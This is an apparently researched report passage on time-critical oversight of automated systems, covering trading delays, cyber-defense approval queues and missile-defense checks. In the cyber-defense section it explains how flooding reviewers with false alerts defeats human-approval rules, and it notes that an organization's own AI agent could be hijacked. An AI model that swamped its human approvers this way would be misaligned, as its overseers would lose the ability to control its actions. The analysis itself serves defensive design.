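At these margins, even the lightest safety check is slow. AgentWall's rule check takes 20 to 40 times as long as the most common winning margin in London. Language models are too slow to enter these races anyway, and some firms build their trading programs into hardware to save time. A rule requiring one firm to run such checks would shut it out of about a fifth of the market's volume, but the checks would hardly affect a pension fund that spreads its purchases over a day.

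### Private gains and public costs

An invented example, based on the model of Budish and colleagues, shows why firms buy speed that does little for anyone else. Between one public price jump and the next, ten investors trade one share each, and each pays the market maker a cent, half the two-cent spread. The jump is 11 cents, so a sniper who takes the outdated quote gains ten. Five firms are equally fast, and one posts the quotes while the other four try to snipe them. Each firm spends two cents over the period to stay that fast.

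Each sniper wins one race in five and earns two cents on average, exactly what it spent on speed. The market maker collects ten cents from investors but loses ten cents in four races out of five, so it also keeps two cents on average. Every firm breaks even after paying for speed, and the investors' ten cents have all been spent on cables and chips.

If a regulator slows one sniper by a few microseconds, that firm never wins again and has no reason to stay in business. Slowing all five equally changes neither their chances of winning nor what investors pay. If all five gave up their expensive equipment, they would still be equally fast and would save ten cents between them. But any one of them could then buy a faster line and win every race, so no firm can safely give up its equipment alone. Budish and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself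 and all end up worse off.

Their data suggest that the dilemma is real. They studied two investments that track the same American share index, a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. In 2005, a gap between the two prices typically lasted 97 milliseconds. By 2011, firms had become so much faster at trading on these gaps that they typically lasted 7 milliseconds. The typical profit from each gap barely changed over those years, and the yearly total for this pair was about $75 million.

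Investors gain something when prices agree sooner, but 90 milliseconds matters little to anyone deciding what a company is worth. Budish points out that companies publish their earnings only about once every eight billion milliseconds, when the market is closed. Investors did gain from computers being faster than the people they replaced on trading floors. Trading costs fell substantially, but according to Aquilina and colleagues, most of the fall came by the mid-2000s, before the races shrank to microseconds. Later spending went mostly toward being faster than other traders.

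### An auction every second

Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges handle orders in batches instead of one at a time. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a fixed interval, such as one second, without showing them to other traders. It then executes them together at a single price where supply meets demand.

If a share is worth $10.11 but a market maker's outdated offer still lists it at $10.01, the first buyer on a continuous exchange gets it for $10.01. In an auction held every second, several firms have time to see the price move and bid. A firm that bids $10.05 loses to one that bids $10.08, and competition pushes the price to about $10.11. The market maker usually has time to cancel its offer, but even if it fails to, it sells at close to the right price. It therefore no longer has to charge investors for the risk of being sniped.

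When auctions are held at regular intervals, a fast firm has an advantage only if news breaks so late in the interval that it can respond before the auction and slower firms can't. If its lead is δ and the interval is τ, this happens for a fraction δ/τ of the news. With one auction per second, a lead of one millisecond matters for 1 in 1,000 pieces of news and a lead of ten microseconds for 1 in 100,000, so few firms would lay a cable to gain such a lead.

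Auctions would also make it much less costly to slow an AI trading system. Traders would have to meet a deadline instead of racing each other, and most news would arrive with some time to spare. A firm could spend a quarter of a second checking an order and still enter the same auction as everyone else, whereas on a continuous exchange that delay would make it lose every race.

The case for auctions has weak points. The model deliberately assumes that nobody has private information, but in London about 70 percent of the price movement that followed trades came from trading outside races. Market makers would therefore still need a spread to protect themselves against better-informed traders. Investors would also have to wait, for half a second on average if auctions ran every second. The wait is trivial for most, but awkward for a firm that must buy one investment and sell another at the same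 moment, if only one of the two trades in auctions. Budish and colleagues chose a short interval partly because much longer ones, such as three auctions a day, might disrupt markets for derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another investment). Budish still lists the best interval as an open question.

The problem is harder when only some exchanges adopt auctions. Shares in most large companies trade on many exchanges, and an auction on one doesn't stop races on the others. Prices elsewhere keep moving between auctions, so traders have a reason to send or cancel their orders at the last possible moment. The advantage from speed is much smaller than before, but it doesn't disappear.

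Critics can also argue that the gain is too small to justify redesigning the market. Aquilina and colleagues concede that ordinary households saving for retirement need not worry about half a basis point. The cost matters more to large investors, who pay it on every trade.

Laboratory markets support the basic mechanism. In *Experiments in High-Frequency Trading* (2020), Eric Aldrich and Kristian López Vargas let participants pay for a faster connection to a simulated exchange. Participants spent less on speed and sniped less under batch auctions than under continuous trading, and trading costs were lower. But they traded in a single market modeled on the theory, so the experiment couldn't test what happens when exchanges compete.

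Taiwan made the opposite change in March 2020, when its stock exchange replaced auctions held every five seconds with continuous trading. The exchange had run on frequent auctions for years, which shows that a large modern market can do so. But the switch is a poor test of which system is cheaper for investors, because it came in the same month that the pandemic threw markets around the world into turmoil. A simple comparison of costs before and after would mix the two effects. The old auctions were also five times as far apart as the ones that Budish and colleagues suggested.

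### Which messages a speed bump delays

A speed bump delays incoming orders but keeps trading continuous. A symmetric speed bump delays every message equally, including cancellations. An asymmetric one delays orders that trade against a quote but lets market makers cancel their quotes without delay. The table shows a hypothetical race in which the sniper is 10 microseconds faster than the market maker, with times given in microseconds after the price moves elsewhere.

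| Delay of 350 microseconds | Sniper's order arrives | Cancellation arrives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 210 | Sniper wins |
| On both messages | 550 | 560 | Sniper wins |
| On the sniper's order only | 550 | 210 | Market maker escapes |
| On both, but the exchange updates the quote itself at 220 | 550 | 560 | Sniper finds no outdated quote |

Delaying every message equally does not by itself protect the market maker, because the messages still arrive in the same order. For that, something has to move faster than the sniper's order.

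The last row describes Investors Exchange, or IEX, which began operating as a US stock exchange in 2016. Judge Rosenbaum (2026), in *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, explains that incoming orders pass through a 38-mile coil of fiber-optic cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds. Market makers' own messages also go through the coil, but price data from other exchanges do not. Those data take 185 to 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centers in New Jersey. The delay is thus just long enough for IEX to learn that a price is changing elsewhere before an order prompted by that change can get through. IEX's software then updates or cancels the outdated quote.

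In an earlier case, IEX showed that 24 percent of its trading occurred in the 0.007 percent of the day when its software detected that a price was about to change. Like the London data, these figures suggest that some firms aim their orders at moments too short for anyone else to notice. In 2022, a federal appeals court in Washington accepted the figures as evidence of latency arbitrage and upheld the regulator's decision to let IEX protect publicly displayed quotes.

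The speed bump is a limited model for overseeing AI because no person can check anything in 350 microseconds. The pause is useful only because a fast program, running under published rules, is ready to act during it. IEX must ask the regulator before changing those rules, so people review them beforehand. The updates the program makes during the pause are therefore a kind of pre-authorized action.

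NYSE American, a smaller sister of the New York Stock Exchange, introduced a similar 350-microsecond delay in 2017. It removed the delay about two years later, after attracting little additional trading. A delay of the same length has lasted on another exchange, which suggests that the length matters less than the rest of an exchange's design.

In 2015, Canada's TSX Alpha exchange began delaying orders that took a quote by a random period of one to three milliseconds, while letting market makers post and cancel certain orders without waiting. This protected market makers against snipers, but also against ordinary investors with large orders. An investor who wants many shares usually sends orders to several exchanges at once. The orders to the other exchanges went through first, and Alpha's market makers could see those trades and withdraw their quotes before the delayed order arrived. A broker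 can compensate for a fixed delay by sending the order to the slow exchange slightly early, but can't time an order to match a random delay.

*The Value of a Millisecond* (2017), by Haoming Chen, Sean Foley, Michael Goldstein and colleagues, found that the delay helped market makers on Alpha avoid losses but raised trading costs across the Canadian market, as market makers elsewhere received more of the orders that lose them money. A Bank of Canada staff paper, *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018), found no evidence of higher costs across the market. Alpha changed its fees when it introduced the delay, so the delay's effect is hard to isolate. The harm is disputed, but there is good reason to be wary of asymmetric delays because they move a loss from one party to another, who may not be a sniper.

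### The dispute over options

The most important recent dispute concerns options, contracts that give their owner the right to buy or sell a share at a set price by a set date. Each share can have many options with different prices and dates, so US exchanges list about 1.5 million options but only about 11,000 shares. When a share's price moves, a market maker may have to update hundreds or thousands of quotes at once, and snipers can trade against any it updates late. Market makers provide more than 99 percent of options quotes, so the precautions they take affect nearly everyone who trades options.

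In September 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, approved an IEX options exchange with the same 350-microsecond delay. Citadel Securities, a trading firm that handles about 30 percent of US trading in options on shares, asked a federal appeals court to overturn the approval. The court refused in May 2026, and the exchange opened on October 2.

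Citadel argued that nobody had shown that latency arbitrage exists in options trading. The SEC had no measurement comparable to the London study, so it relied mainly on its experience with shares and on letters from market makers. One firm reported spending at least $10 million a year to reduce its losses to snipers, and another, Volant Trading, said the cost of keeping up had driven it out of the business. Rosenbaum ruled that this was enough, since the law does not require an agency to have statistics and nobody had submitted contrary evidence. It is weaker as evidence that latency arbitrage actually exists in options trading, because the letters came from firms that stood to gain from the new exchange. The opinion also states that investors lose more than $5 billion a year to latency arbitrage, but that figure appears to be the London estimate scaled up to the world's stock markets, not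 a separate finding about options.

The parties also disagreed about how many ordinary orders the system would affect. IEX calculated that its software would alter quotes during less than 0.001 percent of the trading day on average. Citadel replied that the figure reached 0.2 percent for some options, and that the share of orders mattered more than the share of time. The London data partly support this objection, since races there took up about 0.0001 percent of the day but accounted for more than a fifth of trading volume. But if snipers send nearly all the orders in those moments, a large share means that the software is working. Citadel suggested that ordinary investors' orders might cluster in those moments too, but according to Rosenbaum it gave no evidence.

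Citadel's complaint about fairness is harder to dismiss. IEX updates a quote when the coming price change would hurt the market maker, but not when it would hurt the trader on the other side. Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026) reported that Citadel's lawyer said at the hearing that the rule favored "one sophisticated set of market participants." Rosenbaum accepted that the rule treats market makers differently, but noted that the law prohibits only unfair discrimination. Market makers must display quotes all day for a great many options, which exposes them to a risk that other traders can avoid. If the protection leads them to offer better prices, investors also benefit.

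The claim that the delay will lead to better prices is a prediction. *Eleventh Circuit Review—Reviewed*, a commentary on the legal blog Notice & Comment, notes that the court deferred to the SEC on whether the problem existed and whether the remedy would work. The ruling established that the delay is legal. Trading data from the new exchange could now show whether the delay narrows spreads, which is the kind of evidence Citadel said was missing.

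### Why exchanges keep, drop or oppose delays

Budish uses a model developed with Robin Lee and John Shim to explain why exchanges may not compete to remove races, even if races cost investors money. US exchanges earn almost nothing from trading itself, about a hundredth of a cent per share from each side, because traders can easily take their orders elsewhere. They earn more than $1 billion a year by selling fast connections and data, and an exchange that ended the race would end much of the demand for those products.

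In the model, a single exchange that switched to auctions would attract trading and make a profit. Its rivals would then copy it, and competition would push fees for the new auctions to zero. All the exchanges would also have lost their income from selling speed. Each exchange may foresee this and prefer not to switch. Budish concludes that a regulator might not have to order every exchange to change, because enough support for the first one could lead the others to follow.

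IEX's history only partly fits the model. The clearing house OCC (2026) reported that IEX handled more than 4 percent of US share trading in the third quarter of 2026, and about 8.5 percent of trading on exchanges. An exchange that delays orders can evidently survive and grow among faster ones. But after ten years, most trading still happens elsewhere, and competition has not forced the large exchanges to copy IEX.

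Regulation helps IEX survive. In options trading, an exchange generally may not execute an order at a worse price than a protected quote on another exchange, and must send the order there instead. Traders therefore can't ignore a slow exchange that has the best price. Citadel asked the court to rule that IEX's options quotes did not qualify for this protection, which would have let the rest of the market bypass them. Three options exchanges that expected to compete with IEX filed a brief supporting Citadel.

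Regulators have been more skeptical of delays that openly apply to some orders and not others. The Chicago Stock Exchange proposed one in 2016 that would have slowed only orders that take quotes, but never put it into effect. Cboe, a large exchange operator, proposed a similar delay of four milliseconds for its EDGA exchange in 2019, and the SEC rejected it the following year. A different US regulator oversees futures markets, and in 2019 it allowed ICE Futures to delay some orders in gold and silver contracts by three milliseconds. IEX instead delays everyone's messages equally and gives market makers their advantage through software that follows published rules.

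An exchange can keep a delay without its rivals' agreement, but it can't end the race for speed on its own. The delay protects only the quotes posted on that exchange, and fast traders still take outdated quotes elsewhere. Slowing the whole market would take a rule covering every exchange that trades the same investments, and related investments often trade in other countries.

### Trading halts and the 2010 flash crash

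Latency arbitrage takes small sums from the market all day. Trading halts are meant for rare, severe failures. They last long enough for slower programs, and sometimes people, to respond.

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 percent, on the day. According to the joint report that the SEC and the futures regulator published that year, an important trigger was a program selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, for a large investor. The program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs raised that volume by rapidly trading contracts back and forth, which loosened the limit on the program's selling just as genuine buyers were disappearing, when a firm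 limit was most needed.

The Chicago exchange's computers then automatically paused trading in the futures contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price began to recover. The pause was far longer than the races in London, and it stopped a cycle in which each program reacted to the last one's sales. Because it applied to everyone in that market, no trader fell behind the others by waiting.

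But the pause covered only the futures contract. Many individual shares kept falling, and some traded for a penny because the only quotes left were placeholders that nobody had expected to be used. Exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from recent values. Trading across the whole stock market was never halted, because the fall didn't reach the limit then in force.

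Regulators responded by adding pauses for individual shares and lowering the limits that trigger a halt across the whole market. Since 2013, a fall of 7 percent in the S&P 500 index during most of the day has stopped all US share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent has closed the market until the next day. The 7 percent limit halted trading four times in March 2020. A 15-minute pause lets people read the news, find money and decide whether to buy, but it can't reverse a fall that has a real cause, such as a pandemic.

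Trading halts can also make a fall in prices worse. On August 24, 2015, US exchanges paused individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Traders normally keep a fund's price in line with the shares it holds by buying one and selling the other, but they could not do this safely when either might stop trading. Some funds fell much further than the shares they held. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets after a fall of 7 percent. The rule was triggered twice in four days, the second time less than half an hour after the markets opened. Investors who fear being locked in have a reason to sell before the limit is reached, so the prospect of a halt may speed up the fall it is meant to stop. China suspended the rule the same week.

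Large price moves trigger market halts, but a program can do enormous damage without moving the market that much. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million, yet the market as a whole never came near the limit for a halt. A cap on the number or total value of Knight's own orders could have stopped the program in its first minutes. If set well above the firm's normal activity, the cap would not have delayed any orders on an ordinary day.

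## Cyber defense against automated attackers

A regulator can slow every firm in a market equally, but the defenders of a computer network have no such authority over attackers. Once an intruder is inside the network, defenders may have minutes to stop the intrusion from spreading. When someone discovers a flaw in widely used software, defenders often have days to install a repair before attackers exploit it, though attackers sometimes find the flaw first. An hour's delay can therefore let an intrusion spread, but it may make almost no difference when installing a repair.

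### How fast intruders spread

An intruder usually starts with a single computer, often an employee's laptop, and looks for a way to reach more important machines, such as the servers that hold customer records or backups. Breakout time is how long the intruder takes to move from the first compromised computer to another. It gives defenders a rough deadline, because an intrusion is much easier to stop while it is confined to one machine.

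Meeting that deadline takes four steps. Security software detects suspicious activity and raises an alert. A person or program then triages the alert, which means judging whether it is real and how serious. Someone decides what to do, and the software isolates the computer by cutting every connection except the one defenders use to investigate it. Software can handle detection and isolation in seconds, at least when the intruder does something recognizable. Triage and the decision take much longer if they need a person.

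According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), criminals' average breakout time was 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest intruder needed only 27 seconds. CrowdStrike is a large security company that watches for intruders on its customers' computers. The average was 98 minutes in 2021 and has fallen every year since, reaching 48 minutes in 2024. The company calls the latest drop a 65 percent increase in speed, or a 40 percent reduction in time.

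These figures cover only the intrusions that CrowdStrike saw. Its customers have bought protection that many smaller organizations lack, and undetected intrusions are missing from the data. Breakout time is also measured only when an intruder breaks out. If defenders get better at stopping slow intruders, fast ones make up a larger share of the remaining breakouts, and the average time can fall even though no intruder has become faster. CrowdStrike also sells rapid response to intrusions, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize speed. The 27-second case shows that a breakout that fast can happen, but not how often.

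Many intruders also move much faster than the average. CrowdStrike (2022) reported an average breakout time of 84 minutes for the year to June 2022, but in 30 percent of criminal intrusions the intruder broke out in less than half an hour. A team that took an hour to respond would have been fast enough for an average intrusion but too late for all of that 30 percent.

Some intruders can steal data without moving beyond the first machine they access. In one case from 2025, a caller persuaded an employee of a US law firm to grant remote access to a workstation. Within three minutes, the intruder tried to send files out directly from that machine, but a firewall blocked the connection. About four minutes after gaining access, the intruder began copying files to an ordinary online storage service instead, and kept trying for more than 80 minutes. CrowdStrike's threat hunters noticed before the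 copying was complete. Because the firewall had automatically blocked the quickest route, people had enough time to deal with the slower one.

Other intruders go undetected for so long that approving a response a few minutes sooner makes almost no difference. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on investigations by Google's security consultants, gives a median of 14 days between intrusion and detection in 2025, and 122 days in espionage cases. By then, intruders have usually had ample time to spread beyond the first machine they compromised. The speed of approval matters mainly for intrusions that defenders detect within minutes.

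Mandiant also measured how long criminals take, after breaking in, to pass access to a second group, which may then hold the victim's data to ransom. The median time fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. The second group may not act immediately, so defenders may have longer than 22 seconds to contain the attack. But the faster handover makes triage harder, because an alert about minor malware may be the only early warning of a serious attack.

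### Approval when alerts pile up

Suppose a security team must approve every isolation. Alerts arrive at random, and the team reviews them one at a time, in order of arrival, at a rate of up to 60 an hour. If *a* alerts arrive per hour, the average time to clear one, including the review, is 1/(60 − *a*) hours, which is 6 minutes at 50 alerts an hour and 30 minutes at 58. The team is only slightly busier at 58, but its spare capacity is two alerts an hour instead of ten, so it takes much longer to catch up when several arrive close together.

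If an intruder breaks out after 29 minutes, detection takes four minutes and isolation takes one, defenders have 24 minutes to triage the alert and decide whether to isolate. In this model, the chance that an alert takes longer than *t* hours to clear is e^(−(60 − *a*)*t*).

| Alerts per hour | Average time to clear an alert | Chance of taking more than 24 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 minutes | 2% |
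| 56 | 15 minutes | 20% |
| 58 | 30 minutes | 45% |
| 59 | 60 minutes | 67% |

When 60 or more alerts arrive each hour, the backlog keeps growing until nearly every approval comes too late. Even a team with no backlog would usually be too slow to stop an intruder who breaks out in 27 seconds, since a review takes a minute on average.

An attacker can therefore defeat the approval rule by creating alerts. Eight extra alerts an hour are enough to raise the team's load from 50 an hour to 58. A single burst also works. If 100 false alerts arrive at once, a real one just behind them waits an hour and 40 minutes, and a team that normally receives 50 an hour needs about ten hours to clear the backlog.

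Defenders can face a flood of alerts that nobody intended. After the disclosure of one serious flaw, CrowdStrike (2026) responded to more than 800 leads across its customers in four days, or over eight an hour. Ordinary AI agents add to the load because some of what they do resembles an intrusion. According to the company's blog post, agents produce 2.5 times as many leads as manual activity, but its press release (2026) uses the same figure for how much faster leads from agents are growing. Both claims imply that companies deploying more agents should expect more alerts.

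Defenders can add capacity. With 58 alerts arriving an hour, a team that could review 70 an hour instead of 60 would cut the average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review from 30 minutes to 5. Software can also combine related alerts into one case, as Mandiant recommends. Reviewing the most serious alerts first helps less than it used to, because a minor alert may now precede a major attack. Flooding also has a drawback for the attacker, since defenders can tell from a sudden surge of alerts that something is wrong.

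### Isolation before approval

The team could instead authorize the software in advance to isolate a laptop, for example whenever the laptop starts encrypting files in bulk. The software then acts within seconds, and a person decides later whether to reconnect the laptop. The queue still exists, but a long wait now takes up some of an employee's working time instead of giving the intruder a chance to spread.

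The drawback of automatic isolation is false alarms. Suppose that one alert in 100 is real, that isolating a laptop by mistake loses $200 of work, and that an intruder who breaks out does $100,000 of damage. Isolating automatically then costs an average of 0.99 × $200, or $198, per alert. Waiting for approval costs 0.01 × $100,000, or $1,000, times the chance that approval comes too late. At 50 alerts an hour this is about $18 per alert, so reviewing first is better. At 58 it is about $450, so automatic isolation is better. The two options cost about the same at 56 alerts an hour. The comparison assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, which favors human approval.

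Whether software should isolate a machine automatically also depends on the machine. If isolating a hospital's records server by mistake costs $50,000, automatic isolation costs $49,500 per alert on average. Waiting for approval would be cheaper even if approval always came too late and a real intrusion did $1 million of damage. A sensible policy might therefore let software isolate laptops immediately but require approval for servers that many people depend on, unless the alert is almost certainly real.

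The software also needs authority to suspend user accounts, because isolating one machine doesn't stop an intruder who can log in from another. In 2025, 82 percent of CrowdStrike's detections involved no malicious software. Intruders often log in with stolen credentials and use the same tools as the victim's own staff. That makes false alarms more likely, because the software has to distinguish an intruder from an administrator doing the same things.

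Attackers can exploit automatic isolation by triggering false alarms that lead defenders to shut down their own systems. A cap on isolations per hour limits this damage, but it would also stop further isolations when an intruder really is spreading through dozens of machines. The safest design probably calls a person urgently when the cap is reached, because a single decision can then cover many machines.

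### Which parts of an attack AI speeds up

Lohn (2025), a researcher at Georgetown University, argues in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that AI will do little for steps that are already fast. Ordinary programs can scan a network or change a permission very quickly, and large neural networks are slow by comparison. Physical limits such as the speed of light also apply, and an intruder who moves too fast may attract attention. Lohn expects AI to make more difference to slow, skilled work, such as finding flaws, figuring out how an unfamiliar program works and writing patches.

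Many stages of an attack depend on earlier ones, so one slow stage on the critical path keeps the whole campaign slow. Some of the slowest stages are human decisions about targets and risks, which attackers can shorten by letting an AI system decide. Defenders can delegate too, but they usually have more rules to follow. For example, someone may have to approve wiping a computer or stopping a program that other staff are using. Lohn concludes that where such approvals are the slowest step, faster technology helps attackers more than defenders.

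Intruders became much faster before they had capable AI. In CrowdStrike's figures, criminals' average breakout time, the time they take to move from the first compromised machine to another, fell from nearly ten hours in 2018 to 98 minutes in 2021. The company may have changed its methods, but language models can't explain a drop that came before they were widely used. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to human and systemic failures, although attackers were already using AI. That may change as models improve and attackers get better at using them.

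Lohn also points out that defenders can slow an attacker down. Login screens already do this by locking an account after too many wrong passwords. Defenders could similarly require human approval for large file transfers, bulk encryption or changes to the part of a disk that a computer needs to start up. Attackers won't slow down voluntarily, but an intruder using a stolen account would need the same approvals as the employee who owns it. So would the organization's own AI agent, whether an attacker has hijacked it or it has made a mistake.

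When large transfers need approval, an unanswered request leaves the files where they are, whereas an unanswered request to isolate a computer leaves the intruder connected. Flooding the reviewers with transfer requests therefore doesn't help the intruder directly, though it can stop employees from doing legitimate work, which may be what some attackers want. It may also lead tired reviewers to approve requests without reading them. Lohn accepts that approvals would interfere with productivity and argues that an organization can sacrifice some of it for security. That would be much harder for a design studio that sends huge files all day than for an accounting firm.

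Containment can usually tolerate a delay of seconds. A check by a second AI model would take about two seconds, less than a tenth of even the 27-second record. Human approval can work against an intruder of average speed, but only while reviewers have plenty of spare capacity. Once the queue grows, it is hard to justify requiring human approval before actions that are easy to reverse.

### Patching a flaw before attackers exploit it

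Time to exploit measures attackers' speed as the number of days from the release of a patch (an update that repairs a flaw) to the first known attack that uses the flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) gives Google's averages as 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and −7 days in 2025. A negative figure means that, on average, the first known attack came before the patch was released. Some flaws that attackers used secretly for a long time can pull the average down, so a negative figure doesn't mean that every patch comes too late. When attackers are already using a flaw, any delay in installing the patch prolongs the exposure.

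CrowdStrike also found that attackers exploited 42 percent more flaws before public disclosure in 2025 than in 2024. CrowdStrike's press release (2026) mistakenly gave the figure as 42 percent of all flaws.

Attackers can exploit a flaw soon after someone publishes a working demonstration of how to do it. In the first half of 2026, 88 percent of the exploitation that CrowdStrike observed for such flaws took place within 48 hours of the demonstration's release. That figure is a share of observed exploitation, not a share of flaws. Some early activity is only testing. In the first 24 hours after the disclosure of a Linux flaw in April 2026, about 94 percent of events involved people trying out the published code. But CrowdStrike also found activity linked to Belarus just over 20 hours after the disclosure.

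Most organizations take weeks to install patches. *Verizon DBIR* (2026), Help Net Security's summary of Verizon's annual study of data breaches, reports that the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. Organizations fully repaired only 26 percent of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The study covers incidents up to October 2025, before the surge in flaws found with AI.

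According to SecurityWeek (2026), the median organization had 50 percent more flaws from that list to patch than the year before. An organization that repaired 38 percent of 100 flaws one year and 26 percent of 150 the next would have made 38 repairs and then 39. The two sets of figures are not exactly comparable, but they suggest that organizations did about as much repair work as before while the number of flaws grew by half. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) similarly describes defenders working harder and still falling behind. Abbasi's company, Qualys, contributed an analysis of more than a billion repair records to the Verizon study.

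AI can write patches much faster than organizations install them. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in real software and patched 43 of them, taking 45 minutes on average. Slowing such a system tenfold would add less than seven hours to a process that typically takes 43 days. Most of that time goes into deciding which patches to install first, testing them, waiting until a system can restart, and installing them on every machine. Lohn expects AI to help with this work too, for instance by predicting whether an update will cause problems elsewhere in a network.

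AI that finds security flaws can add to the backlog of unrepaired ones. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes how reports of flaws have outgrown the capacity to handle them, leading some programs that accept reports to close. Defenders could slow the search to match the pace of repair, since a long list of unrepaired flaws protects nobody and may leak, but attackers can use AI to find the same flaws and will keep searching. Sending fewer reports at a time, starting with the most dangerous flaws, would relieve the people doing the repairs without stopping the search.

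Releasing a patch can help attackers, because comparing the repaired program with the old one may reveal the flaw. Google reported in November 2026 that attackers were using AI to make these comparisons. Organizations that wait to install a patch may therefore be in more danger than they were before its release.

### Updates that cause outages

The strongest reason for waiting is that updates can do damage too. *Global outage should make us question the wisdom of AI* (McManus, 2024) recounts how a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows devices on July 19, 2024, and caused chaos at airports around the world. The update was a small file meant to help CrowdStrike's software recognize new attack techniques. CrowdStrike sent it to all customers at once, and a mismatch between the file and the software made Windows crash.

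CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but many that had crashed could no longer start normally and had to be repaired by hand. Some customers took days to recover.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main program in stages, but it had not done so with these smaller files. Afterwards it began staging them too, sending each file to a small group of computers first and then to larger groups if nothing went wrong. It also gave customers more control over when they receive the files.

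If CrowdStrike had sent the faulty file to 1 percent of those computers and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other 99 percent would have gone two hours without the new protection. That delay matters if attackers are using the new technique at the time, but it probably would not have harmed most customers.

In November 2026, a series of outages made hurried patching a political issue. An Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), described failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency within about a week. A network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration also stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and organizations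 were rushing to install the patches.

Officials publicly attributed only one of these outages to the PHP patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems, including the NSA's, had failed to restart properly afterward. The NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance." JPMorgan blamed a software bug and Apple an internal update, and neither mentioned PHP. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, a later version of the story, cites an anonymous source who said attackers had breached an unclassified CIA system, but it does not connect the breach to the outages.

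The Week's *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* cites a newspaper report in which experts blamed most of the outages on attempts to fix flaws that AI had found. It also cites a magazine writer who thought the timing was probably a coincidence. Senator Mark Warner said there was good reason to believe that efforts to make systems safer had caused the outages. The organizations' own explanations establish this cause only for the NSA's outage.

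Microsoft's outage also shows that staging can miss defects. The company said that AI agents did not cause the outage, and traced it partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun deploying in the summer. The defect caused problems months later, during a server upgrade. A test lasting hours or days catches an update that crashes computers immediately, as CrowdStrike's did, but not a fault that appears only when something else changes.

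### How long a patch can wait

How long to delay a patch depends on how exposed the machine is. Suppose that one patch in 200 is faulty, that installing a faulty patch everywhere costs $400,000, and that a breach costs $1 million. Installing a patch everywhere at once then costs an average of $2,000. Trying it on a few machines for two hours first catches four faults in five, which saves an average of $1,600.

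| Machine | Chance of a breach per day | Cost of waiting two hours | Cost of waiting a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet server with a flaw that attackers are using | 1% | $830 | $10,000 |
| Internal computer that attackers can't reach directly | 0.01% | $8 | $100 |

The two-hour trial is worthwhile for both machines. Waiting a day would cost far more for the server than the additional $400 saved by catching every remaining fault. A week's wait would cost $700 for the internal computer. With these numbers, waiting 43 days would cost $4,300 for the internal computer, more than the trial saves, and would give the server a 35 percent chance of a breach before its patch arrived.

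Defenders also can't install every patch as soon as it appears. Lohn notes that if users tolerate only one restart a day, defenders can install updates that need a restart only once a day. Methods that repair a program while it is running would remove this limit. When attackers exploit a flaw before a patch exists, defenders can still switch off the vulnerable feature or disconnect the server, although users lose the service until the patch arrives. Defenders can authorize these steps in advance, as they can with isolation.

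Making an AI system wait an hour for human approval adds only about a tenth of a percent to a patching process that currently takes 43 days. If AI cut the rest of the process to two days, the same hour would add 2 percent. Approval would become a serious obstacle only if organizations could test and install patches within a few hours, and even then they could reserve the fastest route for exposed machines with flaws that attackers are already using.

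## Missile defense

An incoming missile's speed and distance determine how long defenders have to respond. Suppose a ship's radar first detects an anti-ship missile 25 kilometers away, roughly where a missile flying just above the waves comes over the horizon. At 850 meters per second, about two and a half times the speed of sound, the missile arrives in about 29 seconds. If a person spends ten seconds checking the target before the ship fires, the missile covers 8.5 kilometers, about a third of the distance.

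### How a check uses up the time

A ship needs time to launch an interceptor, and the interceptor needs time to reach the missile. In an invented example, the ship takes five seconds to track the missile and launch an interceptor that flies as fast as the missile. Each interceptor succeeds 70 percent of the time. After a miss, the ship takes two seconds to see the result and fire again, but it can't intercept anything within three kilometers.

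| Length of human check | First interception | Second interception | Chance of stopping the missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 km away | 4.3 km away | 91% |
| 5 seconds | 8.3 km away | 3.3 km away | 91% |
| 10 seconds | 6.1 km away | Too close | 70% |
| 20 seconds | Too close | Too close | 0% |

A five-second check fits into the spare time. A ten-second check leaves time for only one shot, so the missile's chance of getting through rises from 9 percent to 30 percent. The ship could compensate by firing two interceptors at once, but it would have fewer left for the next attack. If four missiles arrive together and one person checks them in turn at ten seconds each, the fourth hits the ship before the person starts checking it.

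An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target, and a ten-second check uses about half a percent of that time. U.S. ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California aim at the warhead while it coasts through space, so people have minutes to confirm an attack.

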